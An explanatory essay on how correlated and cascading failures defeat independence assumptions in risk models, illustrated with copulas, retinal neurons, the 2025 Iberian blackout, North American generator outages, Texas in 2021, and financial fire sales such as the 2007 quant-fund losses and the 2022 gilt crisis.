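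*Investigating Extreme Dependences* reports that ordinary correlation and tail dependence have no general relation. The Student-t copula with four degrees of freedom (ν = 4) has a tail dependence of about 0.08 even when the correlation is zero. It also gives joint highs and joint lows the same tail dependence, which may be wrong for a system in which only one direction is dangerous. The Hüsler–Reiss copula, described in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012), has tail dependence for high values but none for low ones.

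Data from ordinary conditions may not show which copula is right. Malevergne and Sornette tested the Gaussian copula on pairs drawn from six currencies, six metals and 22 large American stocks. They could reject it for pairs of metals, but not for most pairs of currencies or stocks. They also could not reject a Student-t copula with enough degrees of freedom. For highly correlated assets, a Student-t copula that passed could have a tail dependence as high as 0.6. Someone who chose the Gaussian copula because it had passed might therefore miss three out of five extreme events that occur together.

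### The Gaussian copula in mortgage securities

Before 2008, banks used the Gaussian copula to price collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pay investors out of a pool of loans, often mortgages. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains how they divided the payments into slices called tranches, with the first N% going to one tranche, the next K% to another, and so on. Investors in the safest tranche lose money only if a large share of the borrowers default, so its risk depends mostly on whether borrowers default together. David Li's one-factor Gaussian copula, published in 2000, could calculate this risk quickly.

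In the one-factor version, whether a borrower defaults depends partly on a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck. Suppose each borrower in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default. If the correlation between borrowers is 0.1, the model gives a 0.4% chance that more than a fifth of them default. If the correlation is 0.3, the chance is 4.3%, although the expected number of defaults is the same.

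The correlation was therefore crucial, and the model treated it as a constant. According to *WARNING* (2010), analysts estimated it from the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against default. These swaps had existed for less than a decade, and house prices had soared throughout that time. If borrowers' defaults became more closely linked when house prices fell, the swap prices would have contained little evidence of it.

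The problem with Li's model, the Gaussian copula, was partly mathematical, but many people knew this and the banks went on using it. Journalists later oversimplified by calling the model the formula that felled Wall Street. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) points out that its authors and others had published the model's dangers in 2006, and that the bank Merrill Lynch hosted a conference in London that year on what should replace it. *WARNING* adds that the literature on credit models was much broader than Li's formula, and that managers ignored warnings from their own analysts while the business was profitable.

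### Many weak correlations

Large errors can also arise without any switching condition, if enough components are weakly correlated all the time. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues measured this effect in nerve cells in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. They recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes, and noted which cells fired in each 20-millisecond window.

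Ninety percent of the correlations between pairs of cells were between −0.02 and 0.1. For most pairs, multiplying the two cells' firing probabilities predicted how often they fired together to within a few percent. But groups of seven cells fired together about 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. Groups of ten fired together several times a minute rather than the predicted once every three weeks, a difference of about 100,000 times.

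The model underestimated how often some patterns occur and overestimated others. In one group of ten cells, it predicted that a pattern with five particular cells firing and the other five silent would occur once every three years, but the pattern occurred once a minute. It predicted that a pattern with only two cells firing would occur every three seconds, but that pattern occurred three times in an hour.

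The result matters for simulators because someone who checked the cells two at a time would have found independence a reasonable approximation for almost every pair, but would have been wrong to assume it for the whole group. The comparison has limits, since a nerve cell firing is not a failure, and an hour of recording contains far more events than a power station's outage records.

Schneidman and colleagues then fitted a model that matched each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation but assumed nothing else. For a group of ten cells, it had 55 parameters, compared with 1,023 for a full table of probabilities, and it captured about 90% of the correlation in the group. The same approach would work for the ten components that share a switching condition. A model that matched the true frequencies of single and paired failures would put the probability of all ten failing at about 92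 in a million, close to the true 100 in a million. But the pair frequencies are hard to estimate, because 27 years of daily records contain only one joint failure on average.

A model based on pairs is not always enough. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2014) studied up to 120 cells and found that such a model needed additional terms for groups of 40 or more. Whether such terms matter seems to depend on the input's statistics and on how the cells connect, according to *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?* (Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues, 2014).

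A threshold rule like the one Watts studied can create a coupling that pairwise tests cannot detect. Suppose three components each fail with probability 0.001, and any two failures always cause the third to fail. If each pair fails together with probability one in a million, every pair will look independent. Multiplying the three marginal probabilities gives one in a billion, but the true probability that all three fail is one in a million, a thousand times higher.

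### When the assumption is safe

Multiplying marginals is accurate when no component has much influence on any other. Keliger and Ráth (2024) prove this in *Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks* for networks whose components change state at random, one at a time, at rates that depend on the states of others. They compare the true probability of each component's state with an approximation that treats the components as independent. The error is at most the largest influence of any one component on another, multiplied by a constant that grows with the time simulated. If each component responds to the average of its neighbours, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of neighbours. This describes a person who can catch a cold from any of 200 slightly infectious colleagues, but not a gas well that depends on one power line, because that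 line has a large influence on the well.

The measure of influence counts every interaction that could occur, whatever state the system must be in for it to happen. A coupling that is strong on one day in 10,000 therefore counts toward the bound as much as one that is always strong, so the bound gives little reassurance about systems with such a coupling.

Keliger and Ráth also bound the difference between a joint probability and the product of the marginals. If the components start out independent, the difference is no greater than the probability that some common source could have influenced more than one of them. In the two-component example, the switching condition reaches both components with probability 0.0001, so a similar bound limits the difference to 0.0001. The actual difference is 0.0000998, which is very close to the bound. However, the bound limits only the absolute error. An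 error of 0.0001 is negligible for an event with a probability of one half but is 100 times the probability of a one-in-a-million event, so an approximation that is very accurate for everyday quantities can be useless for joint failures.

Including the common cause in the model also restores independence. In the two-component example, let S be the event that the switching condition is present. Once we know whether S has occurred, the failure of one component gives no further information about the other, a property called conditional independence. The exact probability of joint failure is then P(S) × 1 + P(not S) × 0.001². Engineers have to know about S before they can include it, as with the open door in Simon's building.

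A model that includes an obvious common cause may still miss some of the dependence between parts. The retinal cells all responded to the same film, so Schneidman and colleagues tried a model in which each cell fired independently given what was on the screen. It needed about 10,000 parameters, and in 232 of 250 groups of ten cells it captured less of the correlation than the model based on pairs. The film did not account for all of the dependence, presumably because the cells also affected one another.

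Finally, some dependence makes joint failure less likely. If two pumps take turns and only a running pump can fail, they never fail together, so multiplying their failure probabilities overstates the risk. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of −0.5, two quantities both exceed their 1-in-100 thresholds about once in seven million trials, compared with once in 10,000 under independence. An energy company might rely on negative correlation to make joint shortfalls rarer if its wind farms tend to produce most when its solar farms produce least. But the correlation would have to persist in extreme weather, which records of ordinary weather can't establish.

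## Power grids: when one disconnection causes the next

Power grids provide some of the best evidence about rare strong couplings. Investigators reconstruct large blackouts second by second, and operators keep outage records for thousands of power stations. Researchers can use these records to test whether the stations fail independently.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators plan according to the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. To check this, a computer removes each element in turn from a model of the grid and recalculates the currents and voltages in the rest. If losing one line would overload another, the operator changes the flows in advance, for instance by having one power station produce less and another more. After a real loss, the operator adjusts the grid again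 so that it can survive the next one.

Checking only single losses keeps the work manageable. A grid with 10,000 elements needs 10,000 checks for single losses, but about 50 million for pairs and 167 billion for sets of three. Operators also test some pairs whose failures would have an obvious common cause, such as two lines on the same towers. Otherwise, the rule protects against failures that come one at a time, with enough time between them for operators to respond.

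The usual calculation also leaves out some effects of a single loss. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that the software for these checks examines flows and transmission voltages in the steady state, after the grid has settled. It does not consider the relays inside power stations, which measure a quantity such as voltage and disconnect the station if the reading is out of bounds. If the first loss would make a relay disconnect a second station, the software may still report that the grid is secure. More detailed programs can simulate relays, but they need a separate run for every event, relay setting and state of the grid.

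### How the Iberian blackout spread

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to find out why. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

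The voltage in a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that injects reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines inject reactive power when they carry little current. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (MVAr).

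Under Spanish rules, wind and solar farms operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a typical setting, a farm that absorbed reactive power took in about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it produced. If its output fell, it absorbed less, and if it disconnected, it absorbed none. Either change raised the voltage.

Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the Iberian grid, and a second swing, involving the whole continental grid, followed at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by switching on more lines and reducing Spanish exports, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

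At 12:32 the voltage started to climb quickly. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha estimate that this removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. The grid also lost 208 MW from smaller wind and solar generators, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, which says the panel had not established why when it published its first report in October 2025. Then groups of plants began to disconnect.

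| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking wind and solar plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
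| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

The three large losses totaled 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Continental Europe keeps reserves for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the missing power alone would probably not have caused a collapse. The loss of reactive power absorption was more dangerous. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at other plants, and it rose again with each further disconnection.

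On a day with normal voltage, losing 165 MVAr of absorption would raise the voltage at neighbouring plants slightly, with no further effect. On 28 April, many plants were so close to their relays' trip voltage that a small rise could disconnect them. The coupling between plants therefore depended on how much margin they had left below that trip voltage, and the switching condition was a voltage high enough to leave very little.

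The first disconnection probably did not cause the second by itself. Overvoltage relays typically act within about a second, but the losses in Granada and Badajoz were 19 seconds apart, and the voltage was already rising for other reasons. The second and third groups of losses came within about two seconds of each other, which fits a chain reaction better. When the panel published its first report, it did not know what had triggered the Badajoz disconnections or most of those in the third group. Its final report describes the whole sequence as a cascade of overvoltage disconnections.

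### What the security checks left out

Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports in its summary of the final report that the grid had been N-1 secure throughout the morning by the operators' own calculations. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings, says that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before and another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish operator ran a security assessment and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

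These assessments could be wrong partly because they assumed that power stations would follow the rules. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, said its daily calculations always assumed that all generators met their obligations, but many did not. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that several large conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. Some plants had relays that disconnected them at voltages they were supposed to withstand, or did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reported that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

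Some relays also measured the voltage in a different place from where the operators did. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the 400 kV transmission grid was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. But the relay was on the transformer's 220 kV side, where the voltage was too high. An operator who watched only the transmission grid would have had no reason to expect the disconnection.

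Correct settings would not have removed the problem entirely. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they started operating. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they left a margin of at most 5 kV, so some plants were allowed to disconnect while the grid was still within its limits.

The operators' models also lacked information about small generators. Rooftop solar panels and other units below 1 MW disconnected in large numbers as the voltage rose, and neither the transmission operator nor the local distribution companies could see this happening. On the transmission grid, the loss of a rooftop panel looks like an increase in demand. Net demand from the distribution networks rose by about 317 MW between 12:32:00 and 12:32:57, and in October 2025 investigators could not tell how much of this came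 from disconnected panels and how much from people using more electricity. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, later showed a clear correlation between the transmission voltage and disconnections of rooftop panels.

Rooftop solar disconnections also helped the cascade spread. When rooftop solar disconnects, distribution networks draw more power from the transmission grid. The panel found that this reduced the load on lines in some other parts of the grid, which raised the voltage further. A model that represents small generators only as a reduction in demand cannot simulate voltage switching them off.

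EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes persistent overvoltages in Spain before 28 April, which frequently disconnected both generators and customers. EPRI, an American research institute, also found that the operator had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units for that day than for any earlier day in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many Spanish power stations, paid for the review, and Red Eléctrica blames power stations for much of what happened. But both EPRI and Red Eléctrica say the grid had less voltage control than planners expected.

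The records that people search for warning signs can also miss very short events. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Europe's rules for classifying grid incidents count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so they did not count the overvoltage that blacked out two countries.

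### Could a better model have caught it?

Albustami and Taha tried adding the missing coupling to a model. For each possible event, their method calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the following moments and predicts which relays will disconnect their plants. They tested it on four standard networks and on a 2,000-node model that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time they examined, and no plant it classified as safe then disconnected.

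*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026), a follow-up study, examines how much fast voltage control a grid needs to stop such a cascade. In one example, a simulated network with 39 nodes suddenly lost demand. One plant's relay disconnected it after 0.16 seconds, and nine more plants followed. When the plants absorbed another 48 MVAr of reactive power, the voltage came down 28 milliseconds before the relay would have acted, and no plants disconnected. Across 108 dangerous events in four networks, relays disconnected plants 1,363 times when there was no control response and never when the response was the right one.

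The researchers deliberately started these networks with small voltage margins and knew how every relay would behave, which a real operator may not know. Albustami and colleagues found that a small error in the voltage at a relay can affect how much control a grid needs as much as a change in the relay's time delay can. In Spain, some relays had settings that broke the rules, and some relays measured voltages that operators did not monitor. Software like this would have needed accurate data from the plants to give a reliable warning.

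Customers can create the same kind of coupling as generators. Large data centres disconnect when the voltage moves outside a set range, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared this way after a fault in July 2024, according to Albustami and colleagues. Losing that much demand raises the voltage for everyone still connected.

### Why cutting off customers did not help

Most automatic schemes for preventing grid collapse respond to low frequency. When power stations fail, demand exceeds supply and the remaining generators slow down, which lowers the frequency of the alternating current. Relays then disconnect some customers to restore the balance.

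The schemes in Spain and Portugal started at about 12:33:19 and worked as designed, but they were built for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage, and those customers also stop absorbing reactive power. EPRI warns that such schemes sometimes make overvoltage worse. Some also disconnect customers' rooftop panels, so the grid loses supply as well as demand.

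Many Spanish substations had shunt reactors available, coils that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had switched some of them off minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had to switch them back on by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

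More inertia would not have been enough to prevent the Iberian blackout, though some commentators blamed a lack of it. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

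### Do power stations fail independently?

The N-1 rule deals with the next few minutes or hours, but planners also have to decide years ahead how much generating capacity to build. The traditional method reduces each generator's history to the fraction of time it is unexpectedly unavailable, then combines these fractions on the explicit assumption that generators fail independently. North American planners usually aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years.

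Suppose a grid has 100 identical generators, each unavailable 5% of the time on normal days and 25% of the time on the coldest 1% of days, for an average of 5.2%. If the generators failed independently at that average rate every day, 20 or more would be unavailable about once every 14,000 years. In this grid, it would happen about three times a year.

Murphy, Apt and colleagues tested the assumption in *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America*, using more than two million outage records from 2012 to 2015. The records cover about 8,000 generators, which make up around 85% of the generating capacity in the mainland United States and the Canadian provinces. They built an hourly history of lost capacity for each generator and added these up for each of eight regions.

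They then used two methods to simulate the totals that independent failures would produce. In the first, they cut each generator's history into blocks of consecutive hours and reshuffled each generator's blocks separately. This kept the lengths of outages realistic but removed any tendency for different generators to fail together. In the second, they drew random failures for each generator at its observed rate. They ran each method 1,000 times and checked whether the real totals were higher than 99% of the simulated ones at any point in the upper half of the distribution. In a stricter test, they checked whether a region that bought enough capacity to meet the reliability standard under independence would in fact have missed it.

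| Regions out of eight | Reshuffled histories | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| More simultaneous outages than independence allows | 6 | 7 |
| Enough to miss the reliability standard | 4 | 4 |
| More than independence allows, without the two worst weather episodes | 5 | 7 |
| Enough to miss the standard, without the two worst weather episodes | 3 | 4 |

Leaving out the two weather episodes, Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the extreme cold of January 2014, made little difference. Simultaneous outages exceeded the level predicted for independent failures in every season. The first test is fairly easy to fail because it compares the curves at many points, and any one point may exceed the limit by chance. The stricter test is more convincing, and four regions, including Texas, failed it.

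The gap is easiest to see in ReliabilityFirst, a region that covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and the Great Lakes. On average, about 5.7% of its capacity was unexpectedly unavailable, but the highest figure was 22.6%. If its 1,441 generators had been the same size and failed independently, the unavailable share would have had a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points and would hardly ever have exceeded 9%. Differences in generator size widen the range, but not nearly enough to reach 22.6%.

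The regions in Florida and the West, which showed the least evidence of simultaneous failure, may just have had four quiet years. In September 2011, a few months before the records begin, the western region lost 7,000 MW in one disturbance, more than in any event during the study.

These tests cannot separate common causes from couplings, because the simulated histories leave out both. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt) examines one common cause, the weather, using 23 years of records for 1,845 generators in PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States.

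In their model, the probability that a working generator is still working an hour later is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−βX)),

where X lists conditions such as the temperature and the demand for electricity, and β contains the weights that fit that generator's history best. A similar formula gives the probability that a failed generator stays out of service. All types of generator turned out to be sensitive to temperature. Gas and diesel generators were especially likely to fail in the cold, and nuclear generators in the heat. The model predicted outages considerably better than the traditional method did.

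The model has the same structure as the switching-condition example in the previous section. Once the temperature and demand are known, the generators fail independently, so each needs only a few parameters. But one generator's failure still has no effect on another. If two gas-fired stations share a pipeline, the model can link them only through the weather, and it cannot represent a cascade like the Iberian one.

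Correlated failures can greatly increase the capacity a grid needs. Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020) estimated in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability* that accounting for temperature raised the reserve PJM needed in 2018–19 from 15.9% to 22.9% above peak demand. PJM's customers were safe despite the faulty assumption because PJM had bought a reserve of 26.6%, more than its own method required.

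Simultaneous outages can also start cascades in the network. In *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019), Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues used copulas to make components near each other more likely to fail together initially, as in a storm. They simulated the resulting cascades on a model of the Polish grid and on an artificial 10,000-node grid laid out like the western United States. Stronger correlation raised both the risk of a large blackout and the share of that risk that came from larger sets of initial failures, which the N-1 rule does not test.

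### Texas in February 2021: gas and electricity

The blackouts in Texas involved two systems that different organisations planned separately. ERCOT was responsible for the electricity grid's reliability, while private companies ran the gas wells and pipelines under a different state regulator. In its worst case for the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT assumed that about 14,000 MW of gas, coal and nuclear generation would be out of service, based on outages in recent, milder winters. According to FERC and NERC's investigation, an average of about 34,000 MW was unavailable for more than two days. That figure includes wind and solar generation, so the comparison is rough, but ERCOT's worst case was clearly far too mild.

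Most of the difference probably came from the cold itself. FERC and NERC attributed about 44% of the unplanned generator outages in Texas and neighbouring states to freezing equipment, and about 27% to problems with the supply of natural gas. Of the gas-fired units with fuel problems, 60% had already failed or lost output before the first deliberate power cuts, so power cuts to gas facilities could have started the fuel problems of at most the other 40%. Multiplying 27% by 40% suggests that this coupling set off no more than about a tenth of the outages, although it may have made many others last longer.

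Murphy, Sowell and Apt's approach could have represented how the cold affected generators, but it would have missed how the power cuts affected gas production. It would also have needed data on colder weather than in the recent winters ERCOT used for its worst case.

Texas also came close to a second kind of cascade. Early on February 15, the frequency of the grid stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective relays could have disconnected many of the remaining generators, and the whole grid might have collapsed. The power cuts prevented this by bringing demand back in line with supply, but they also weakened the gas supply. Planners could not simply avoid the cuts, so they needed to know which customers to leave connected.

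### What planners have changed

A Texas law passed in 2021 requires the state to identify critical gas facilities so that utilities can avoid cutting off their electricity. This weakens the coupling between gas and electricity. The law also requires power stations and important gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather, which reduces the effect of a common cause of failures in both systems.

Since June 2025, PJM has counted each type of power station's capacity according to how much it contributes in the hours when a shortage is most likely, based on records of how stations performed in past weather. Gas turbines tend to fail together in extreme cold, so one without backup fuel counts for only about 60% of its rated capacity, compared with about 95% for a nuclear station. The earlier method assumed that failures were independent of one another and of the weather. The new one still relies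 on outage records, which can't include a type of cascade that has never happened. For example, continental Europe had never had a blackout in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose before 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

For Spain, the panel recommended that renewable plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, that shunt reactors switch on automatically, and that the grid stay below 420 kV. It also asked operators to check the relay settings at power stations and to update emergency schemes so that they respond to fast changes in voltage. The recommendations are voluntary. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

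The panel also recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation, which could help to reveal couplings before they cause a disaster. A plant that disconnects alone at a moderately high voltage does little damage, but the disconnection shows that its relay is set too low or measures the voltage in the wrong place. If many plants have the same fault, they may all disconnect on a day when the voltage is high everywhere.

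Researchers are also simulating many more combinations of events than the N-1 rule requires. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (December 2026) reports on a study in *Joule* that examined billions of possible triggers for a European blackout, at emission levels from today's down to zero. The study found that the grid could become more vulnerable as emissions fall. Spending an extra €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission, about 2% of what Europe now spends on its electricity system, could reduce the risk.

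## Finance: forced sales and the limits of testing firms one by one

Financial firms that own the same assets can affect one another even if they have no contracts with each other. If a fall in price forces one firm to sell, its sales push the price down further, and every other owner loses money. Some of those owners may then have to sell too. Economists call this a fire sale.

### How a shared asset links two funds

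Suppose two funds each hold 100 worth of the same asset. Each paid for it with 80 of borrowed money and 20 of its investors' money, called equity. Leverage is assets divided by equity, so both funds have a leverage of 5, and both aim to keep it there.

If the price falls by 5%, each fund's assets shrink to 95. Its debt stays at 80, so its equity drops to 15 and its leverage rises to 6.3. To return to a leverage of 5, each fund must cut its assets to 75, so it sells 20 and repays debt. A supervisor who tested either fund by itself at fixed prices would conclude that it loses 5 and remains sound.

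Now suppose that every 10 sold lowers the price by 1%. The two funds sell 40 between them, which lowers the price by 4%, and each loses a further 3 on its remaining 75. That leaves each with 12 of equity, so each has to sell another 12 and loses another 1.4 as the price falls again. The selling continues in smaller and smaller rounds. The table shows how much equity each fund has left when the selling stops, assuming that each round of sales is made at the price before that round.

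| What the supervisor tests | Equity left, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One fund at fixed prices | 15 |
| One fund, counting the effect of its own sales on the price | 13.0 |
| Both funds together | 9.6 |
| Ten such funds together | 0 |

Testing one fund alone misses most of the extra loss, even if the test includes the effect of that fund's own sales on the price. With ten funds, the first round of sales lowers the price by 20%, which wipes out each fund's remaining equity of 15.

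Real funds do not adjust after every small price change. If these two sold only when their leverage passed 6, a 4% price fall would cause no sales, but a 5% fall would start the spiral. The leverage limit is the switching condition. Records of smaller falls would show the two funds gaining and losing together because they own the same asset, but would give no sign that one could harm the other.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

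Quantitative equity funds choose shares with computer models. Many are market-neutral, meaning they buy some shares and bet against an equal amount of others by selling them short, so that moves in the whole stock market roughly cancel out. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost over 30%. The bank's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, the probability of even one such day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸, so the bank was almost certainly using the wrong distribution.

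Because hedge funds keep their positions secret, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The amount invested in share i is −(Rᵢ − R)/N, where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and R is the average return across all N shares.

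The strategy's average profit fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably because more funds were competing for it. A fund in 2007 would have needed leverage of about 9 to earn as much as the strategy did in 1998. Khandani and Lo used 8, the figure for 2006.

| Date | Return at a leverage of 2 | Return at a leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
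| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The American stock market rose on the first two of these days, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the losses. Khandani and Lo suggest the following sequence:

- A large fund or bank trading desk, perhaps one with losses on mortgage investments, suddenly closed its market-neutral share portfolio to raise cash or reduce risk.
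- Its sales lowered the prices of shares it had owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares it had sold short. Other funds had studied the same data with similar models and held similar positions, so they lost money.
- Those funds cut their own positions to limit the damage, which moved prices further against all of them.
- By Friday 10 August the selling had mostly run its course, and prices moved back.

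Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the funds' own trades caused the losses. If bad news about the companies had been the common cause, there would have been no reason for prices to recover so quickly. A leveraged fund that kept its positions all week would have lost only 1.7% (summing daily returns), while one that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of its money.

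Khandani and Lo ran the same simulation for August 1998, when Russia's default forced hedge funds, including Long-Term Capital Management, to sell bonds on a large scale. They found no unusual losses. An analyst using the 1998 crisis to test whether bond-market trouble could spread to market-neutral share funds would have concluded that it could not. By 2007, more firms were active in both markets, and the share strategies had attracted more money and were probably using more leverage.

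In a sequel, Khandani and Lo (2008) used about 805 million trades to look for the start of the episode. Their simulations suggest a brief burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one that began when the market opened on 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying what others are in a hurry to sell seem to have withdrawn, so each sale moved prices more. Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect and call their hypotheses speculative. They also quote a contemporary analyst, Rothman, who thought the funds' risk models had understated the danger because they left out the other funds. In his words, the models were "not calibrated for quant managers/models becoming our own asset class".

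### The gilt crisis of September 2022

British pension schemes that promise a set income must pay it decades from now, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To offset this, many invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which own UK government bonds (gilts) that also gain value when rates fall. The funds buy many of these gilts with borrowed money, largely through repo, a short-term loan secured by bonds.

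On 23 September 2022, the UK government announced a "mini-budget" with large tax cuts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) reports that the interest rate on gilts rose by more than one percentage point in four days. A rise of that size lowers the price of a 20-year gilt by about 20%. The leverage of LDI funds rose from just under 2 at the start of the month to 2.7. To reduce it, the funds sold gilts and repaid loans, but their sales lowered the price of the gilts they still owned.

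On 27 September, the rate on 30-year gilts rose by 0.67 percentage points between morning and evening. Fund managers told the Bank of England that several LDI funds would probably soon owe more than they owned. Cunliffe (2022), the Bank's deputy governor, wrote that the funds would have had to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to them would then probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral, driving "a potentially self-reinforcing spiral". The Bank started buying gilts, which, according to its paper *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, broke the feedback loop and gave the funds time.

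Pinter and colleagues report that LDI funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the mini-budget. The Bank of England (2024) reports that LDI and pension funds together sold about £38 billion in the first three weeks, when average daily trading in long-term gilts was £12 billion. Three firms made 70% of the LDI sector's sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*.

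The mini-budget was a common cause that would have lowered gilt prices even without forced sales. To separate the two effects, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that LDI funds owned heavily with gilts of similar maturity that the funds owned lightly. The mini-budget should have affected both groups about equally, so they attributed the price gap between the groups to the funds' selling. Their article puts the gap at about 7% at the peak of the crisis, and *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), the working paper behind it, puts it at around 10%. Both attribute about half of the total price fall to the forced sales. The true share could be larger, because the comparison leaves out any amount by which the selling lowered the prices of all gilts.

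The pension schemes had plenty of money. The LDI funds' debt was at most 15–20% of the combined assets of the funds and the schemes that owned them. Pinter and colleagues give an example of a scheme with £100 that wants to own £150 of gilts. If it borrows £50 itself and gilts fall by 20%, its remaining £120 of gilts easily covers the debt. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall leaves the fund with £120 of gilts and £120 of debt. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but its trustees may need days to approve a transfer, and the fund has to sell gilts before then.

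The two arrangements look the same if an analyst adds the scheme and the fund together. Only a model that keeps them separate and includes the delay in moving money between them would show the forced sale. In support of this explanation, Pinter and colleagues found that pooled LDI funds, which need several pension schemes to send money at once, sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single investor.

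The Bank had not tested this coupling in advance. Cunliffe told Members of Parliament that the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

### How much separate tests miss

A stress test estimates how much a firm would lose in an imagined crisis. Supervisors have usually tested banks against a shared scenario, such as a deep recession, but have assumed that the banks would not react to it. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote that supervisors' tests "still lack a genuine macro-prudential component", meaning one that covers the whole financial system (quoted in Cont and Schaanning, 2020).

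Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire Sales, Indirect Contagion and Systemic Stress Testing*, built a model in which banks do react. A bank does nothing while its losses leave it within its leverage and capital limits. Once it breaches one, it sells assets, prices fall, and all the other banks revalue what they own, which may push some of them over their limits too. If bank j sells a fraction f of everything it owns, bank i loses about

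f × Σ hᵢhⱼ/D,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two banks' holdings of each asset, D is the depth of the market for that asset, and the sum runs over all assets. In the example of the two funds, D is 1,000, because selling 10 lowers the price by 1%. The sum is then 100 × 100/1,000 = 10, so if one fund sold a fifth of its assets, the other would lose 2.

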